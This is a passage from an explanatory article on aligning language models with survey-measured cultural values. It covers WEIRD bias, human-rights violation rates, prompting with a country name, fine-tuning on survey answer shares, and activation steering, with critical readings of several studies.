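| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 11.9% |
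| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 14.7% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 14.0% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 15.6% |

All the correlations are positive, so even BLOOM, trained on 46 languages, leaned towards WEIRD countries. By the same measure, the study samples in papers at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, leaned further towards those countries than any of the models did, on all five traits.

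Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which they call the most WEIRD of the five models, did about as badly as Qwen, and Llama-3 did worse than Qwen. When they repeated the test with regional human rights charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa, GPT-4 again had the fewest violations under all three, but GPT-3.5 had the most under the Southeast Asian charter, at 16.7%.

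The differences are also small. The published percentages rise in steps of about 0.3 points, which implies roughly 350 answers per model, so the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM is about 13 answers. The three judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, so each model helped judge its own answers. Their labels differed from the final human labels on 9% of a sample of 150 answers.

Some of the answers counted as violations describe a violation without approving of it. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections. Others are plainly objectionable. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

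BLOOM's results may be due to a poor understanding of the survey questions. This would make its answers more haphazard, which would lower its correlation with every WEIRD trait and also make it agree with more offensive statements. The study can't separate this from a real difference in values, so it shows at most that a less WEIRD model isn't automatically a better one.

### When a majority rejects a right

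The dilemma is real even if these five models are poor evidence for it. When the WVS asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, 91% of respondents in New Zealand answered "never", compared with only 23% in Tajikistan. Most of the other respondents in Tajikistan chose an answer between "never" and "always", which could be just one step from "never" on the ten-point scale. Still, a model that matched the answers from Tajikistan would answer "never" less than a quarter of the time.

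One reply is to match people only within limits. Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the target distribution with a window of reasonable answers. If $R$ is the set of permitted answers and $h_o$ the share of people who chose option $o$, the new target for each permitted option is

$$D(o) = \frac{h_o}{\sum_{r \in R} h_r}$$

and everything else gets zero. If "never" is the only permitted answer on wife-beating, its target is 100% in every country. On the importance of free time, where every answer is permitted, the target doesn't change. The limits would probably apply to a minority of questions, since Zhou and colleagues' judges found no violation of the Declaration in at least 84% of any model's answers.

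But someone has to set the limits of the window, and critics can fairly object that this brings the developer's own values back in. Human rights documents are a better basis for those limits than a company's preferences. The regional charters share most of their principles with the Universal Declaration, so the limits need not be purely Western. These documents don't settle everything, because the charters also differ (the African one stresses collective rights, for example) and governments, rather than the people who answered the survey, adopted them. Zhou and colleagues see Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, as a partial way to build in such limits.

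Another reply is that a national majority includes people with very different stakes in the answer. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" method that estimates how much each person $i$ would value a reply, $j_i$, and combines the $n$ ratings as

$$w_\alpha = \left( \frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the formula gives to the people who are worst served. Suppose nine people rate one reply 10 and the tenth, whom it puts in danger, rates it 1, while all ten rate another reply 6. With $\alpha = 0$ the formula is a plain average, and the first reply scores higher, 9.1 to 6. With $\alpha = 2$ the second scores higher, 6 to 5.3. The method protects minorities without a list of forbidden answers, but it assumes that different people's ratings are comparable, and someone again has to choose $\alpha$.

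A model can describe an opinion without sharing it. It can state that only 23% of Tajikistanis chose "never" and also say that wife-beating is wrong. A close match to a country's answers is clearly desirable when a user asks what people there think, but that doesn't mean the model should adopt the majority's view when the user asks for advice.

### Naming the country in the prompt

The easiest way to move a model towards a country's population is to name the country in the prompt, and the wording makes a large difference. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) compared four prompts on 101 WVS questions, in 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt only translated the question. The other three added "I am from India", "Answer as if you are from India", or "How do you think someone from India would answer?", with India replaced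 by the relevant country.

They measured the normalised Wasserstein distance between each model's plain English answer and the human answers, then subtracted the distance after changing the prompt. A positive figure means the new prompt brought the model's answers closer to the human ones.

| Model | Translation only | User's country | Persona | Forecast | Usable answers, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
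| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 96.3% |

Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the four models. It cut GPT-5.4's distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single written answer with a whole distribution. If half a population chooses each end of a scale, for example, any single answer is 0.5 away from the distribution.

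Prompts helped most in countries where people's answers differ most from the models' defaults. Three models gained most from forecasting for Jordan, and gains were also large for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen got worse. Religion was the easiest subject. Trust in institutions was hard, and GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

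Local models had no advantage. On the Arabic questions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, the answers of the Arabic-focused Jais-2-8B-Chat moved slightly away from people's answers when it was asked for a forecast (−0.022), while those of the four large models moved closer by 0.036 to 0.121. Jais is far smaller than those models, so its size may explain the result better than its origin.

The success of forecasting fits the earlier finding that models describe opinions better than they act them out. But prompting has limits, since "I am from India" is the closest of these prompts to what an ordinary user might write, and it had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Wedgwood and colleagues don't assume it should have had a larger effect, because a user who mentions her country isn't necessarily asking for its majority opinion.

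Everyday choices show a similar pattern. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four equally valid options, each from a different culture. When no country was named, British and American options together accounted for 35% of the choices, after adjustment for how often each of the 12 cultures appeared. An even split would have been 17%. Ethiopian and northern Nigerian options accounted for 3% each.

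When the prompt named the user's location and asked for a locally appropriate choice, the models picked the right culture's option 50% to 66% of the time. But in every model this widened the gap between well-represented cultures, such as the British and the Korean, and poorly represented ones. In Gemma 3n it grew from 0.104 to 0.189. The study concludes that prompting deepens the inequality, which is true only in relative terms. Naming the location alone raised the share of northern Nigerian options chosen for users from there by 25 to 37 percentage points. Nigerian users are therefore much better off with the prompt, though it still works less reliably for them than for British users.

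The models' choices barely changed when the prompt instead included a fact about the culture behind each of the four options and named no user. This is weaker evidence of deeply entrenched preferences than *DiSCo* suggests, because equal information about every option gives a model no reason to change its choice.

### Training on survey shares

Training changes the model itself, so the effect doesn't depend on what the user writes. The software uses the same distance as the measurement, between the model's option-letter probabilities and the shares of people who chose each option, but adjusts the model to reduce that distance rather than only reporting it.

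For a survey question that names a country or group, it reads the option-letter shares $m_i$ in the usual way and compares them with the human shares $h_i$, typically by Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with natural logarithms:

$$L = \sum_i h_i \ln \frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

This number is the loss, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Next, the software works out how the loss would change if each letter's logit rose slightly. For a softmax the answer is very simple:

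$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = m_i - h_i$$

A letter with too large a share has a positive value, so its logit should fall, while the logit of a letter with too small a share should rise. The software traces these corrections back through the network, adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and moves on to the next question.

The table shows one such correction applied to the invented logits from the question about trusting a partner with money. The human shares are also invented. For simplicity, the correction subtracts the full value of $m_i - h_i$ from each logit.

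| Option | Human share | Model's share | $m_i - h_i$ | Model's share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A great deal | 50% | 22% | −0.28 | 34% |
| B. A fair amount | 30% | 67% | 0.37 | 53% |
| C. Not much | 15% | 7% | −0.08 | 9% |
| D. Not at all | 5% | 3% | −0.02 | 4% |

Training on only the most popular answer, A, instead sets the target for A to 100%. The loss then keeps falling until the model gives A nearly all the probability, although half the population chose something else. Wu and Bodhwani list SubPOP, which uses the answers of demographic subgroups, among the projects that train on the full distribution of answers.

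A good fit to the training questions is weak evidence that the training worked, because the model could have memorised the answers. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues thought it was unclear how well such training would generalise to new questions. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing on whole questions, groups or combinations of traits that were left out of training, and checking that related surveys don't put the same item in both the training and test sets.

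*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* includes a test of this sort. The researchers took Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and found the five groups it matched worst on the importance of God, all of them American. They trained it on those groups' most common answers to 236 other WVS questions, none about religion, rather than on the share of people who chose each answer. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Then they asked the model about God again, 100 times for each of 63 groups.

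The match improved for all five target groups, by 16.8% on average, so some effect of the training had carried over to an unseen topic. For the Chinese groups, however, the distance grew by 50.2% on average. The training had pushed answers towards religion even when the prompt described a Chinese person, and the five worst-matched groups were now all older Chinese people. The match for Slovak groups, whose religiosity is close to Americans', improved by 10.4% without any training on Slovak data. The same procedure failed on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, which matched Chinese groups 13.9% worse after being trained on them.

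The harm was not statistically significant when averaged over all the groups outside the training set, and it appeared only in the breakdown by country. The evidence is limited to one question and three countries, but the mechanism makes sense. If all the training examples come from Americans, a general shift towards American answers lowers the loss, and the model doesn't need to learn when to apply it. Training on many countries at once should work better, because when the same question has different Chinese and American targets, no general shift can fit both, and the model has to use the country's name.

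### Steering the model from inside

Activation steering needs no training. It changes a model's activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next, as the model runs. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* applied it to three small open-weight models with 600 invented dilemmas. In one dilemma, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The score is the softmax over the logits for A and B alone, with the order of the options randomised.

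To find a direction for secular values, the researchers ran the model on each training dilemma twice, once with the secular option attached and once with the traditional one, and averaged the differences between the activations. This average is the steering vector $v$. On new dilemmas they added a multiple of it to the activations $h$ in four layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ moved the models towards traditional values, and increasing $\alpha$ beyond about 0.5 or 0.6 had no further effect. On average, combining the vector with a detailed description of a country brought the models closer to Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the cultural map than either method did alone.

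Steering the models along one axis also moved them along the other, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit of intended movement. Some coupling is realistic, because the two axes have a correlation of 0.47 among real countries. But the coupling makes some targets hard to reach, such as a country whose people are secular and still put security first. Steering also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. With the vector and the description together, Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%, while Llama's fell by less than two percentage points.

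### Do closer letters change what the model writes?

They don't have to. The loss above uses only the restricted softmax over the option letters, so it ignores the option mass. A model could reach a perfect loss with 5% of its probability on the letters and go on writing the replies it always wrote. Using the letters' probabilities in the full vocabulary, $p_i$, fixes part of this. If $M$ is the option mass, then $p_i = M m_i$, and the usual training loss becomes

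$$-\sum_i h_i \ln p_i = -\sum_i h_i \ln m_i - \ln M$$

The first term on the right still rewards matching the human shares. The second term penalizes a low option mass, and is about 3 when $M$ is 5% and zero when $M$ is 100%. With this loss the model also learns to answer with a letter, but it still learns nothing directly about what to write when a user describes her marriage and asks what to do.

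Fine-tuning and steering vectors can both affect all of a model's text, but the studies above don't show whether they shift it in the intended direction. The fine-tuning study allowed replies of at most ten tokens and read a number from each. The steering study measured letter logits and multiple-choice accuracy, and its researchers acknowledge that these don't capture the effects on open-ended writing. There is good reason to doubt that the intended shift carries over to such writing, since the most likely letter and the written answer often differed in older models, and questionnaire scores had almost no relation to free-text completions in STONIC. A proper test would collect free replies to the same dilemmas before and after training and have people from the target country judge them without knowing which were which.

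Developers who care mainly about a model's written replies can train on them directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses human-feedback training to make a single small model present several perspectives in its replies. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring such a model by coverage, the share of people's views that a reply includes, and validity, the share of the views in the reply that people actually hold. If people hold four views and a reply presents five, three of which match, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%.

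Surveys would still be useful here because, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, a developer could poll a population to find out which answers have enough support to count as reasonable. The developer would use the percentages to decide which views a reply has to include, not how often the model should express each one. They would still have to choose whom to poll, because a view with 2% support in Sweden may have 60% in Jordan.
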